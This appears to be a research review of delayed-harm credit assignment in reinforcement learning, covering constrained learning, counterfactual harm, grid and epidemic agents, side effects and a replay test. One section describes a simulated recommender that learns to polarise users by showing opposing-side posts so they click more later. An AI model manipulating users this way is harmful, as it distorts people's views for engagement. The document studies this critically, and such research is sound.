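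A second task was a version of the video game Catch in which the agent gets no reward until it has tried to catch all 20 balls. With synthetic returns, the agent learned to catch all 20 within 60 million steps. Without them, the same agent averaged 13 after 200 million steps, and it needed a discount factor of 0.99 to do that well, whereas the agent with synthetic returns used 0.9. Raposo and colleagues also report reaching human performance on the Atari game Skiing with 25 times fewer steps than the previous best agent, though their learning curves for that game show only the four best runs of each agent.

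Cascading harm breaks two assumptions of this method. The first, built into the gate, is that past states matter at a single later moment, but a cascade can produce a harm signal at every step while it stays in the sensitive region. The second is that the contributions of past states add up. Suppose a vulnerable user shares a rumour only after seeing both of two posts, and each post appears half the time, independently of the other. The best additive fit predicts a harm of 0.25 when only one post appears and 0.75 when both do, but the true values are 0 and 1. The agent would learn to avoid posts that are harmless by themselves and would underestimate the harm of the pair.

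#### Credit from accept/reject labels

Low and colleagues work with harm directly, and their agent has less information. It knows neither the cost of a step nor the limit on the total cost, and has only labels that record whether a run, or the part of it so far, has broken the limit. A recurrent network reads the run step by step and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the run has not yet broken the limit. For example, factors of 0.99, 0.98, 0.3 and 0.97 multiply to 0.28, and the third step gets most of the credit for the predicted violation.

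Taking −log of each factor turns the product into a sum. The four steps then have costs of 0.01, 0.02, 1.20 and 0.03, which standard constrained learning can use. If the designer wants at least 90% of runs to be acceptable, the limit on the average total cost is −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

Low and colleagues tested this on 12 simulated robot tasks with runs of 100 to 1,000 steps. The average cost stayed under the hidden limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, compared with five for a simpler method that tries to learn the cost and the limit separately. Performance suffered somewhat. On one running task, for example, the agent earned 21% less reward than a standard agent that had the true costs.

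In these runs, however, the labels came every 5 or 20 steps. At 20-step intervals, a 1,000-step run had 50 labels. Low and colleagues also tried a single label at the end of each run, on four of the tasks and with 5,000 labelled runs. The average cost was under the limit of 25 on two tasks, slightly over it on a third (26.6) and about twice the limit on the fourth (50.8). I think the single-label result is more relevant to platforms, where a harm report usually concerns a whole episode and rarely follows a series of labels marking earlier steps as safe.

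The learned costs tended to peak near the step where the total passed 25. That step triggers the violation, but in these tasks every earlier unsafe step contributed just as much. Low and colleagues describe the credits as a useful signal for control rather than a recovery of the true costs. For the dieting posts, a method like theirs might put most of the blame on the last few posts before the teenager fell ill.

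Their labels are sparse but never late, so the label at step 40 describes the run up to step 40. With a 50-step reporting delay, each label would describe the run only up to 50 steps earlier, and a network that fitted the labels perfectly would place every drop 50 steps too late. A single label for the whole run avoids this if the researcher waits for all the reports before labelling, but it also gives the weakest results. The method therefore handles slow damage better than late reports, and Hiremath's testbed has only late reports. Nobody seems to have tested the method in that testbed.

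### Harm compared with what

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) defines harm as a worse outcome than the same person would have had under a reference action, whereas so far in this report harm has meant that something bad happened. In the paper's medical example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the best total outcome, 30, but in half the cases the patient would have done better on medication. Surgery at only the first point gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

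Written out, the harm rate of action a against a reference action a′, for people in state x, is

HR(x; a, a′) = P(Y(a) < Y(a′) | x),

where Y(a) is the outcome a person would have under a. Nobody ever observes both outcomes for one person, so the data cannot settle how they are correlated, and the researcher has to assume a value. This matters a great deal. Suppose both outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a is better by 0.5 on average. If the two outcomes are independent, a harms 36% of people. At a correlation of 0.9 it harms 13%, and at a correlation of 1 it harms nobody. All three cases fit the same observed data.

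To train a policy, Li and colleagues subtract β times the estimated harm rate from each outcome and then run an ordinary learning algorithm on the result. They simulated 1,000 people over 20 steps and repeated the simulation 100 times. In the simpler of two simulated worlds, a policy trained on outcomes alone scored 2.30 with an average harm of 0.126. Compared with that policy, β = 0.1 lowered the outcome by 2% and the harm by 44%. (The paper's main text attributes these reductions to β = 0.5, but the detailed results attribute them to β = 0.1.) With β = 0.5, the outcome fell by a quarter and the harm by 66%. Raising β further only lowered the outcome. In the second world, where outcomes and transitions are non-linear, β = 0.9 lowered the outcome by 11% and the harm by 64%.

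These results make the method look better than it is, much as the stored sets do for Hiremath's platform, because the simulated outcomes have a correlation of 1 between actions and Li and colleagues gave the method that value. They also varied the assumed correlation on a set of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. The estimated harm rate at β = 5 ranged from 0.081 to 0.113, compared with 0.268 for the policy that ignored harm. That is reassuring, though these harm rates are estimates that depend on the assumed correlation.

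Their comparison also covers only the outcome at the same step, so a post that does its damage 50 steps later would count as harmless. But the definition suits a network simulator, because researchers can rerun a cascade with a different action and count the difference in sensitive activations over any number of steps.

Hiremath's signal has no such comparison. Suppose an aggressive choice of starting nodes leads to 12 active sensitive nodes, and a conservative choice would have led to 9. The signal is 1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, and an agent that chose aggressively would be penalised as if it had caused all 12 activations. It caused three more than the conservative choice would have, and twelve more than showing nothing at all. The designer has to pick which of these baselines to use, and neither is obviously right for a recommender.

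### Delay settings to vary

Credit assignment is about as easy as it can be in a testbed with a fixed delay, complete and accurate reports, and one stimulus at a time. Researchers can relax each of these conditions separately while still knowing the true cause, and score a method by the share of blame it assigns to that cause.

The simplest change is to make the delay random. If each harm takes between 25 and 75 steps to be reported, with every value equally likely, the average delay is still 50, but each signal could come from any of 51 earlier steps. This can make learning easier for an agent with a low discount factor, because early reports are discounted much less. At γ = 0.9, the average discount weight rises from 0.005 to 0.014. A harder and more realistic setting would make the delay depend on the harm, because the most serious cases may take longest to be reported.

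Missing reports do the most damage when they are uneven. Suppose two communities suffer equal harm, but people report 60% of it in one and 20% in the other. The agent receives three times as much harm signal from the first community and learns to send risky posts to the second. Low and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of cases matters. Their method normally labels the runs it is least certain about, but when they labelled 1,000 random runs instead, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of the 12 tasks. A platform has even less control because it cannot choose which harms people report. Hiremath's signal is capped at 1, which would hide the missing reports in large outbreaks. With 40 sensitive nodes active and three quarters of the reports missing, the signal would still be 1.

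False reports become a serious problem when real harm is rare. If 20 steps in 1,000 are harmful and 5% of all steps are mislabelled, there will be 19 correct reports of harm and 49 false ones. Low and colleagues tested wrong labels on four tasks, with 1,000 labelled runs for each. They describe the method as robust to moderate noise, and on three of the tasks the average cost stayed under the limit of 25 with up to 10% of labels wrong. On the fourth, a hopping robot, it rose from 18 to 34 with only 5% wrong. With 20% wrong, three of the four tasks exceeded the limit. Random errors are less harmful than coordinated ones, which occur when users report a post together to get it removed. Hiremath warns that a platform with a lasting record would make such mistakes persist, and suggests requiring several signals before adding to the record, but the reported experiments use an exact signal.

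Hiremath's runs each have only one stimulus, so they don't test overlapping causes, which require at least two at once. The simulator assigns blame to nodes, so if a harmless local news post were added and passed through the sensitive region at the same time as a dangerous rumour, it would afterwards face the same restrictions.

Comparison with an alternative can fail here too, for example when two posts would each have activated the same ten sensitive nodes. Removing either post leaves all ten nodes active, so neither seems to have caused any harm, even though removing both would prevent it. One solution is to add the posts one at a time, in both possible orders, and average each post's effect. The first post added accounts for ten activations and the second for none, so each post averages five.

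## What trained agents do in simulated grids, epidemics and recommenders

An agent that has learned which action caused a harm must still avoid that action before the next harm begins. Researchers have looked for this foresight in agents trained on simulated power grids, epidemics, a cellular world and a news feed. The most useful evidence comes from comparing a trained agent with a simple rule based only on the next step. If the simple rule does as well, either the agent has not learned to plan ahead or planning ahead helps little in that testbed.

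### Power grids

Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid operator RTE, models electricity transmission in five-minute steps as demand rises and falls. In its usual settings, a line that stays over its limit for three steps disconnects, and its flow moves to other lines, which may then overload. An agent therefore has 15 minutes to respond to an overload, but the cause can be much older, because an arrangement of lines that was safe in the morning may fail at the evening peak.

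Dwivedi, Tajer and colleagues (2024), in *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures*, trained agents on a grid with 59 lines and 36 buses, the points where lines meet. At each step the agent can disconnect a line, reconnect one or do nothing. A line is unavailable for 15 minutes after the agent switches it and for an hour after it fails from overload. The agent acts only when a line reaches 95% of its limit. Its reward is higher the further the lines are below their limits, and a blackout ends the episode with a penalty.

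The score is survival time, the number of steps before a blackout, up to a maximum of 8,062 (28 days). Dwivedi and colleagues averaged it over 32 test episodes on the 36-bus grid and 34 on a 118-bus grid. On the 118-bus grid, the agent acts only when a line reaches its full limit.

| Agent | Steps survived, 36 buses | Steps survived, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 4,734 | 4,372 |
| Only reconnects lines | 4,744 | 2,814 |
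| Optimisation program that switches lines to relieve overloads | 4,063 | 4,004 |
| Learns with random exploration | 5,929 | 4,813 |
| Learns with physics-guided exploration | 6,657 | 5,767 |

The learning agents did better than doing nothing on both grids, but the optimisation program did worse. On the larger grid, an agent that reconnected whichever line had the highest predicted immediate reward survived 36% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. Reconnecting a line adds capacity, but it also changes the flow on every line nearby. The two worse results suggest that relieving the current overload can leave a grid in a worse position for the next one.

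In the paper's text, the physics-guided agent's gain over the baselines on the smaller grid is 25.2%, which matches the randomly exploring agent's gain over doing nothing. In the results table, the physics-guided agent's gain is 41%.

#### Why exploration causes blackouts

Agents explore by trying actions whose effects they do not know. Dwivedi and colleagues' agents explored 99% of the time at first, and this fell to 5% over 26,000 interactions on the smaller grid. Because the agents act only when a line is close to its limit, they try random actions when the grid is least able to absorb a mistake. Disconnecting a random line then often causes a blackout, which ends the episode. The agents therefore gain little experience of the states that follow a good decision, and their estimates of those states' value stay poor. In Hiremath's graph, by contrast, a harmful cascade does not end the run,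 so an agent can keep exploring.

The physics-guided agent uses a standard approximation from power engineering to avoid the worst trials. If line k disconnects, the flow on line ℓ becomes roughly

F_ℓ + LODF_ℓ,k × F_k,

where F is the flow before the disconnection and the factor LODF (line outage distribution factor) is the share of line k's flow that moves to line ℓ. The factor can be negative, because removing one line may draw flow away from another.

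Suppose line A carries 55 units and has a limit of 50. Line B carries 20, and its factor on A is −0.4, so disconnecting B would reduce A's flow to 47. But if line C carries 45 with the same limit, and B's factor on C is 0.3, C's flow would rise to 51. The method rejects disconnecting B because it would relieve A but overload C. It makes this check for every line the agent may disconnect, adds the possible reconnections, and tries the action with the best estimated reward.

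About 91% of the trained agent's actions in stressed states were disconnections. Cutting a line can start a cascade, as in the three-line example earlier, but in a meshed grid the right cut can also prevent one.

Dwivedi and colleagues then penalized the agents for switching lines. Under the highest penalty, the randomly exploring agent did nothing in 93% of stressed states and survived 4,916 steps, little better than never acting. The physics-guided agent did nothing in 47% of stressed states and still survived 6,761 steps. A penalty on intervening can therefore make an agent look cautious when it has only failed to find interventions that justify the penalty.

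#### How far ahead the agent plans

The agent's planning horizon is fairly short. Its discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a blackout an hour away counts 89% as much as an immediate one, but one a day away counts only 6% as much. Once trained, the agent also looks only one step ahead when it makes its final choice. It picks out the five permitted actions with the highest learned long-term values, then uses a physical approximation to choose the one with the best estimated reward at the next step.

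Survival time is a limited measure of harm because a brief local outage and a national one both end the episode. The averages come from the best model of each kind, with no figure for how much they vary between training runs. The learning method dates from 2016, and newer agents may well survive longer. The results for doing nothing and for the optimisation program don't depend on the age of the learning method, since neither involves learning.

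### Epidemics

Harm in an epidemic is delayed, since a person who is unprotected today may infect a neighbour next week, who then infects others. ML-fairness-gym, a set of simulations from Google researchers for studying fairness over time, includes a contact network in which an agent hands out vaccine. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a harder version of this environment.

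#### Vaccinating a network

The disease spreads by the susceptible-infectious-recovered rule, and each person in the network belongs to one of two groups. The agent may vaccinate one person per step, which moves a susceptible person straight to the recovered state. Its reward is the share of people who are not infected.

In the original version, recovered people are permanently immune. In the harder version, they become susceptible again with probability 0.2 per step, so immunity lasts five steps on average. An infection lasts about 200 steps, since the chance of recovery is 0.005 per step. With one dose per step, the agent can keep only about five people immune at a time through vaccination, so it must repeatedly choose the people whose protection matters most over the next few steps.

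Xu and colleagues also wanted the two groups to receive equal treatment over the whole run. They divided each group's total vaccinations by its total new infections and called the difference between the two ratios the bias. Comparing the groups only at each step can miss unfairness that shows up in the totals. In their loan example, a bank rejects one blue applicant and 100 red ones on the first day, then approves 100 blue applicants and one red one on the second. The two groups have the same approval rate each day, but over both days the bank approves 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones.

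A ratio of totals is harder to train on than a sum of per-step penalties, because a single step has no bias of its own to penalise. Xu and colleagues solved this by differentiating the ratio. If a group has received S doses and had D infections, one more dose raises its ratio by about 1/D, and one more infection lowers it by about S/D². With 10 doses and 20 infections, a dose adds 0.05 and an infection subtracts 0.025. The method trains separate networks to predict each group's future doses and infections, so an action gets credit for infections it will prevent later.

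The resulting agent had a bias of 0.01 and earned as much reward as an agent trained on reward alone. A simpler method that subtracted past bias from the reward also reached a bias of 0.01 but earned much less reward. Another method, which discouraged only an increase in bias at the next step, left a relatively large bias. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the longer horizon made the difference, because the methods differ in other ways too.

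The fairness measure is a weak fit for a testbed for harm because an agent can improve its score by letting infections rise. Suppose two groups have 10 doses each, and the first has 20 infections while the second has 10. Their ratios of doses to infections are 0.5 and 1, and the agent could close the gap by letting the second group's infections rise to 20. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not limit the number of infections, and they show that their method still works when the objective includes an extra term to control it.

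#### A controller at every node

*Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) puts a controller at every node of a 50-node network. At each step, a controller can raise or lower its node's protection, which represents quarantine or vaccination, by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without protection, an infected neighbour infects a node with probability 0.25 per step, and full protection reduces this by 90%. Infected nodes recover with probability 0.15 per step and can catch the infection again.

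Delay has two sources. Protection takes ten steps to rise from zero to full, and a controller observes only its own node and direct neighbours, so it cannot see an outbreak three links away. By the time a neighbour is infected, it is too late to reach full protection.

Sinha and colleagues estimate whether a small outbreak will grow from

ρ = 1 − δ + βλ,

where δ is the recovery probability, β the infection probability and λ the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, which is larger in networks with well-connected hubs. A value above 1 means that a small outbreak tends to grow, much like a branching factor above 1. For the training network ρ is 1.71, which implies a λ of about 3.4. Under this approximation, the same protection at every node would have to exceed about 0.92 to bring ρ below 1. Since protection is expensive in this task, a good policy has to concentrate it where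 it does the most good.

All 50 controllers share one reward, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributed. At each step, the researchers used the simulator to compute what the next state would have been if one controller had acted differently while the other 49 acted the same, and repeated this for every controller and action. The credit for an action is its estimated return minus the average estimated return of that controller's possible actions, weighted by the probability of taking each. If raising, keeping and lowering protection have estimated returns of 10, 9 and 8, and the controller takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 9.3 and raising protection gets a credit of 0.7. Training was clearly worse when every controller received the same credit.

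The policy also worked on networks outside its training, each starting with 25 infected nodes. It eradicated the infection on all four types of 100-node network within 50 steps, and on three of the four types of 1,000-node network. On the fourth, whose hubs had many more links than those in the training network, it held the infection to 10% to 15% of nodes. A simpler neural-network policy with the same training allowed about 30% on that network and also failed to eradicate the infection on two others. These results come from the best of ten training runs for each design, so a typical run may do worse.

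After eradicating an infection, the controllers kept a low level of protection. When the researchers introduced new infections, this reduced the peak slightly more than spreading the same total protection evenly. A simpler explanation than preparation for a second outbreak is that a controller with no infected neighbours has no information about whether the disease has gone or is a few links away, and a little protection barely lowers the reward. Sinha and colleagues call the difference minor and leave it for further study.

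#### One person avoiding infection

In ContagionRL (Rakhshandehroo and Coombs, 2025, *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations*), the learning agent is one person on a square map with 40 others who do not learn. The agent chooses where to move and how closely to follow precautions such as wearing a mask. Its risk of infection rises with the number of infected people nearby and falls with their distance. Infection has no reporting delay, because the episode ends as soon as the agent catches the disease. The agent has to predict where infected people will go.

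The simple rule used for comparison moves the agent in one of eight directions or keeps it still, whichever would put it farthest from the nearest infected person. When other people moved at random, this rule typically kept the agent healthy longer than any of three standard learning algorithms did, though average survival times were similar. When people moved in a regular cycle between home and work, the trained agent did better than the rule on average.

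This result about foresight is plausible. Random movement leaves an agent little to learn beyond keeping its distance, whereas a commute repeats, so a trained agent can avoid a place before the crowd arrives. A network testbed whose cascades start and spread entirely by chance would also leave little to learn, so an agent that failed to beat a cautious rule there might still have foresight.

The results also depend heavily on the reward. Agents that received a fixed reward for each healthy step performed poorly. The best reward calculated a direction away from everyone else, especially infected people, and rewarded the agent for moving that way. Survival fell sharply when the researchers removed the directional part, so much of the agents' skill came from the reward, which used everyone's position even in tests where the agent could observe only people nearby. Agents with a limited view did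 better than agents that could observe the whole map, possibly because they received less irrelevant information.

New infections among the other 40 people were 21% less frequent with the best trained agent than with one that moved at random. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs explain this by saying that a healthy agent does not pass on the disease. That looks doubtful, because their episodes end when the agent becomes infected, so it should have no opportunity to infect anyone. A likelier explanation is that careful agents stay uninfected into later parts of the epidemic, when new infections may be less common.

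### Side effects in a cellular world

The grid and epidemic agents all have a reward that depends on the harm they are supposed to prevent. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests whether agents avoid damage that the reward ignores. Its world is a board of living and dead cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three living neighbours, and a living cell dies unless it has two or three. All other cells stay as they are.

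These rules produce shapes that stay stable, repeat in a cycle, grow or travel. A row of three living cells, for example, flips between horizontal and vertical forever. Removing an end cell kills the other two at the next step, because each has only one neighbour. In a crowded area, removing one cell can alter a large part of the board.

The agent moves around the board adding and removing cells next to it. It earns three points for each living cell it creates on a blue goal square, one for each unwanted red cell it removes, and one for reaching the exit. Green patterns don't affect the score, but they often lie beside the goals. The agent also freezes the cells around it, so damage to a green pattern may not appear until the agent has moved away.

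To measure side effects, the simulator runs the same board twice, once with the agent and once without. It then continues each run for another 1,000 steps and records how often each square holds each type of cell. The side effect is the smallest total change needed to turn one record into the other. Moving a cell by one square counts as about 0.2, moving it by five squares as 0.76, and adding or removing a cell as 1. Like Li and colleagues' harm rate, this measure compares the agent with a reference action, which here is doing nothing. Averaging over 1,000 steps prevents a cycling pattern from counting as damage merely because the two runs are at different points in the cycle.

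Wainwright and Eckersley considered a penalty based on comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. For an agent driving a car, doing nothing would mean letting go of the wheel, so the penalty might teach it to crash.

The benchmark has 100 fixed levels for each type of test. In some, the agent has to build or clear patterns without disturbing stable ones nearby. In others, a fenced-off source creates new cells at random, which makes it harder to tell the agent's damage from ordinary change. In the levels most relevant to delayed harm, the agent only has to reach the exit. It can pass through randomly growing cells, which recover after a disturbance, or through repeating patterns, which do not.

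Both routes have much the same immediate effect, a few missing cells, so a penalty on immediate change treats them alike. The agent has to learn that one kind of damage repairs itself and the other lasts. Harm from posts differs in the same way. A burst of angry replies may fade within a day, while a false accusation that reaches as many people may ruin someone's life, and the two can look identical in the data on the first day.

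Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with PPO, the same family of algorithms that Hiremath and Low and colleagues use. The agents completed their tasks but tended to cause large side effects. A simple penalty for changing the board made them safe only in limited situations. These agents are old, and newer ones might do better. But an agent has no reason to protect the green patterns unless something in its training gives it one, and getting better at earning points does not.

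Wainwright and Eckersley also warn against tailoring penalties to the benchmark. Directly penalising changes to green cells would improve scores, but the agent would learn which colour to avoid without learning anything about lasting damage. They call this cheating and allow only penalties that do not favour any colour. The same risk applies to any testbed with a fixed sensitive region, because an agent can learn the region's location and will then fail when the vulnerable people are somewhere else.

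### Recommenders that change their users

Looking further ahead reduces harm, or at least could, in the tests so far, but it can cause harm in a recommender. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) describe what they call user tampering, in which a recommender learns to shift people's opinions because the change makes them easier to please later.

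A recommendation affects whether the user clicks now, and it may also affect the user's opinions, which then affect later clicks. An agent that maximises total clicks can earn reward through either route, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. The paper defines a recommender as exploiting tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's preferences.

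#### The simulated users

In the simulation, the agent recommends 30 posts to one user at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a set probability of clicking on each type of post. A "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. A "moderate left" user clicks on 30% of left-wing, 25% of centrist and 10% of right-wing posts. The right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user clicks on 40% of centrist posts and 20% of the others.

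Tampering is possible because a left-wing or right-wing user who receives a post from the opposite side becomes more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this rule on research suggesting that contact with opposing views can increase polarisation. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each click. It observes how many posts of each type it has recommended and how many the user clicked on, but not the click probabilities.

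A short-sighted agent would never show right-wing posts to a user it had already identified as strongly left-wing, since they get a quarter as many clicks as left-wing posts, but a far-sighted agent might. In an invented example, each right-wing post raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 5 percentage points. Showing 30 left-wing posts would produce 12 clicks on average. Showing seven right-wing posts first would raise the chance to its 75% maximum, and with 23 left-wing posts after them, the sequence would produce about 18 clicks.

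#### What the agent learned

With every user except the centrist, the trained agent spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence showing centrist posts and posts from one side, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although these got few clicks. For the rest of the sequence it showed posts the user now agreed with more strongly. The agent behaved similarly with users whose preferences it had not encountered in training.

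The agent's treatment of the centrist is the most convincing evidence. In this simulation, nothing the agent shows can polarise a centrist, and the agent recommended what the centrist already liked. An agent that had learned a fixed order of posts, or that pushed everyone in one direction, would have treated the centrist like the other users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a simple comparison recommender that picks posts at random for the first third of the sequence and then keeps showing the type with the most clicks per post. It earned about as much reward as the trained agent. They see this as a further cause for concern, because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative policy even though a safer one would have earned nearly as much. But the comparison recommender also polarises people. Its ten random posts include three or four from the opposing side on average, so some of its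 later clicks come from the same shift in opinion. A cleaner test, following the paper's own definition, would train a second agent in a world where posts don't affect opinions and compare the two policies.

#### How foresight and delayed harm interact

The discount factor determines whether an agent gains by tampering with users. In the invented example, showing one right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks now and adds 0.05 to every later recommendation. The agent gains overall once the discount factor exceeds about 0.86. At 0.9, it would tamper, yet it would give a harm reported 50 steps later only 0.5% of its full weight.

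Raising the discount factor gives later harm more weight, but it also increases the reward from tampering. Whether the agent behaves better depends on the size of the penalty relative to the gain in clicks. When nobody reports the harm, as in this simulation, a longer horizon only strengthens the incentive to tamper.

Other remedies have problems too. Some proposals for preventing agents from interfering with their own rewards require that the user's hidden opinions not affect what the agent observes next. A recommender cannot meet that condition, because clicks are useful only insofar as they reflect the user's opinions. Another approach estimates the user's initial preferences and rewards the agent for what a user with those preferences would have clicked on. This removes the incentive to tamper, but someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting too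 few political posts. To avoid this, the designer would have to distinguish natural changes of opinion from those the recommender induced, which is itself a difficult research problem.

#### How much the simulation proves

The simulation has three sources, five training users and 30 recommendations, and its designers wrote the rule by which polarisation raises the agent's reward. The result therefore cannot show how often real recommenders tamper with their users or how strong the effect would be. Real users also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the feed, and much of what they watch is not political. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the model highly simplified and list more varied content, longer sequences and more realistic users as future work.

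Kasirzadeh and Evans also used basic Q-learning, which keeps a separate value estimate for each state and action and, given enough training, converges to the best policy. This guarantee supports the conclusion that manipulating users is part of the best way to earn clicks in this simulated world. Commercial systems need neural networks, which have no such guarantee. The experiment doesn't test whether a large commercial system would find the same strategy, and Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest repeating it with a neural network.

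The simulation has no cascade, because each user interacts only with the feed. The agent also received no signal that polarising users was harmful, so the experiment cannot show whether such a signal would have made it stop. Researchers could test this directly by adding a network through which polarised users influence their contacts, and a complaint that arrives long after the posts that caused it.

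## The exposure, washout and replay test

A platform that records the harm a post caused should handle the post better when it returns. Hiremath's two-run test, the Replay Suppression Diagnostic, checks whether it does. The concern is that Lagrangian penalties fade once harm reports stop, so the same cascade may happen again if the post returns after a period without reports.

### The three phases

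1. Exposure lasts 500 steps. The simulator picks one of its 20 stimuli at random and switches it on, and the agent chooses how aggressively to spread it.
2. Washout lasts 200 steps. The stimulus is off, and the last of the delayed harm reports from the exposure arrive in the first 50 steps.
3. Replay lasts 500 steps. The simulator returns the observable state to its starting value, erases the agent's memory and switches the same stimulus back on.

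The policy stays frozen throughout. The agent's memory is whatever a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. Only memory stored in the environment, such as a log of where harm happened, persists into the replay.

A penalty weight affects behaviour only by changing the policy's parameters during training, so once the policy is frozen, it doesn't matter whether the weight has faded. The test therefore does not reproduce the fading penalties that motivate it. The 200-step washout still lets any short-lived record on the platform fade, so only lasting records can affect the replay.

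### The measures

Reach(t) is the number of active nodes at step t, and Sens(t) is the number of those in the sensitive region. Three measures compare the replay with the exposure:

- Re-amplification gain (RAG) is the highest Reach(t) in the replay divided by the highest in the exposure.
- The area ratio is the sum of Reach(t) over the replay divided by the same sum over the exposure.
- The sensitive-mass ratio is the sum of Sens(t) over the replay divided by the same sum over the exposure.

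A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. An invented example with five steps per phase shows how the ratios can differ:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Peak | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure, reach | 2 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 30 |
| Replay, reach | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Exposure, sensitive nodes | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Replay, sensitive nodes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

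RAG is 5/10 = 0.5, the area ratio is 20/30 = 0.67 and the sensitive-mass ratio is 3/10 = 0.3. The replay cascade peaked at half the height of the exposure cascade. It also lasted longer, and most of the reduction was in the sensitive region, neither of which RAG alone would show.

Replay return measures how much making an agent safer reduces its reward. It is the agent's discounted reward during the replay divided by that of an agent trained on reward alone. If the reward-only agent earns 50 and a safer agent earns 41, the safer agent's replay return is 0.82. Discounting gives early steps more weight, so at a discount factor of 0.99, the first 100 of the 500 steps carry 64% of the total weight.

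Action-shift distance measures how much the agent's behavior changed between the exposure and the replay. At each step it takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities in the two phases, then averages over steps. Suppose that at one step an agent chooses the aggressive, moderate and conservative options with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the exposure, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the replay. The distance at that step is ½(0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. A distance of 0 means the probabilities were identical.

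### Why the replay matches the exposure

Hiremath proves a "no-go" theorem: if the environment always responds to the agent in the same way, a frozen policy with its memory erased will produce the same cascades in the replay as in the exposure, on average. The condition is

P(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ, ξₜ) = P₀(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, aₜ),

where xₜ is the observable state, aₜ the action and ξₜ everything the platform has stored. The platform may keep records, but they must not affect what happens next. The proof is by induction:

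1. Both phases start from the same observable state, and the agent's memory is blank. The frozen policy therefore picks its opening action with the same probabilities in each.
2. Suppose the two phases have had the same distribution of states and actions up to step t. The agent's memory depends only on that history, so its next action also has the same distribution.
3. By the condition, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and in the same way in both phases. The two distributions therefore still match at step t + 1.
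4. Repeating this to the end shows that the two complete runs have the same distribution, so any quantity computed from them has the same average.

Hiremath infers from this that if the average cascade differs between the phases, either the agent chose its actions differently in the replay or the environment responded differently.

The theorem follows almost directly from the setup. Hiremath holds fixed everything that determines how a run unfolds, so it unfolds the same way on average. The result is still useful as a calibration, because a ratio clearly different from 1 must come from a changed action or a changed environment.

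The condition doesn't quite describe Hiremath's graph, however. Two sets of active nodes with the same summary statistics look identical to the agent but can have different outgoing links, so the next observation depends on more than the current observation and the action. The proof still works if the simulator restores the full set of active nodes at the start of the replay, because that set can then replace the observable state. If the simulator matched only the statistics, the replay could differ from the exposure even with no safeguard.

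### Results when the environment does not change

Hiremath ran the test on ten random 250-node graphs, with 20 episodes on each. The methods below all leave the environment's response to the agent unchanged:

| Method | RAG | Area ratio | Sensitive-mass ratio | Replay return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Delayed costs passed back to earlier steps | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
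| Recurrent policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Policy shown the platform's harm record | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Shield that blocks risky actions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

An agent trained with an ordinary Lagrangian penalty gave results similar to the delayed-cost agent's. For comparison, RAG fell to 0.33 when Hiremath let the platform's record change how cascades spread.

The theorem guarantees a score near 1 for the reward-only, delayed-cost and recurrent agents, so their scores confirm only that the simulator works as intended. The recurrent agent's score is the easiest to misread. Hiremath had erased the agent's memory, so the score is not evidence that memory doesn't help.

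The reward-only score of 1.08 is a little high. One possible cause is that an average of ratios tends to exceed 1 even when both phases have the same distribution. If each phase is equally likely to peak at 40 or 60 nodes, the four possible ratios are 1, 1, 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.04. The bias is much larger when some cascades die out early. If one exposure in 200 stopped at 3 nodes and its replay reached 60, that episode alone would raise the average by nearly 0.1. Dividing the average replay peak by the average exposure peak avoids the bias.

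#### The shield's unexplained 0.78

Before each action, the shield simulates the next 100 steps many times and blocks the action if the expected number of sensitive activations is too high. Hiremath tuned the threshold so that the shield kept the same return, 82%, as the platform with the active record. A shield with a fixed threshold kept only 65%.

A shield that is equally cautious during exposure and replay shrinks both cascades. If it halves the peak from 60 nodes to 30 each time, RAG is still 1. Hiremath attributes the lower RAG to shields preventing replay by persistently avoiding risky actions, but a score of 0.78 requires the shield to have been stricter in the replay or absent from the exposure. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error is about 0.05 even if the published standard deviation of 0.15 describes the spread across only ten graphs.

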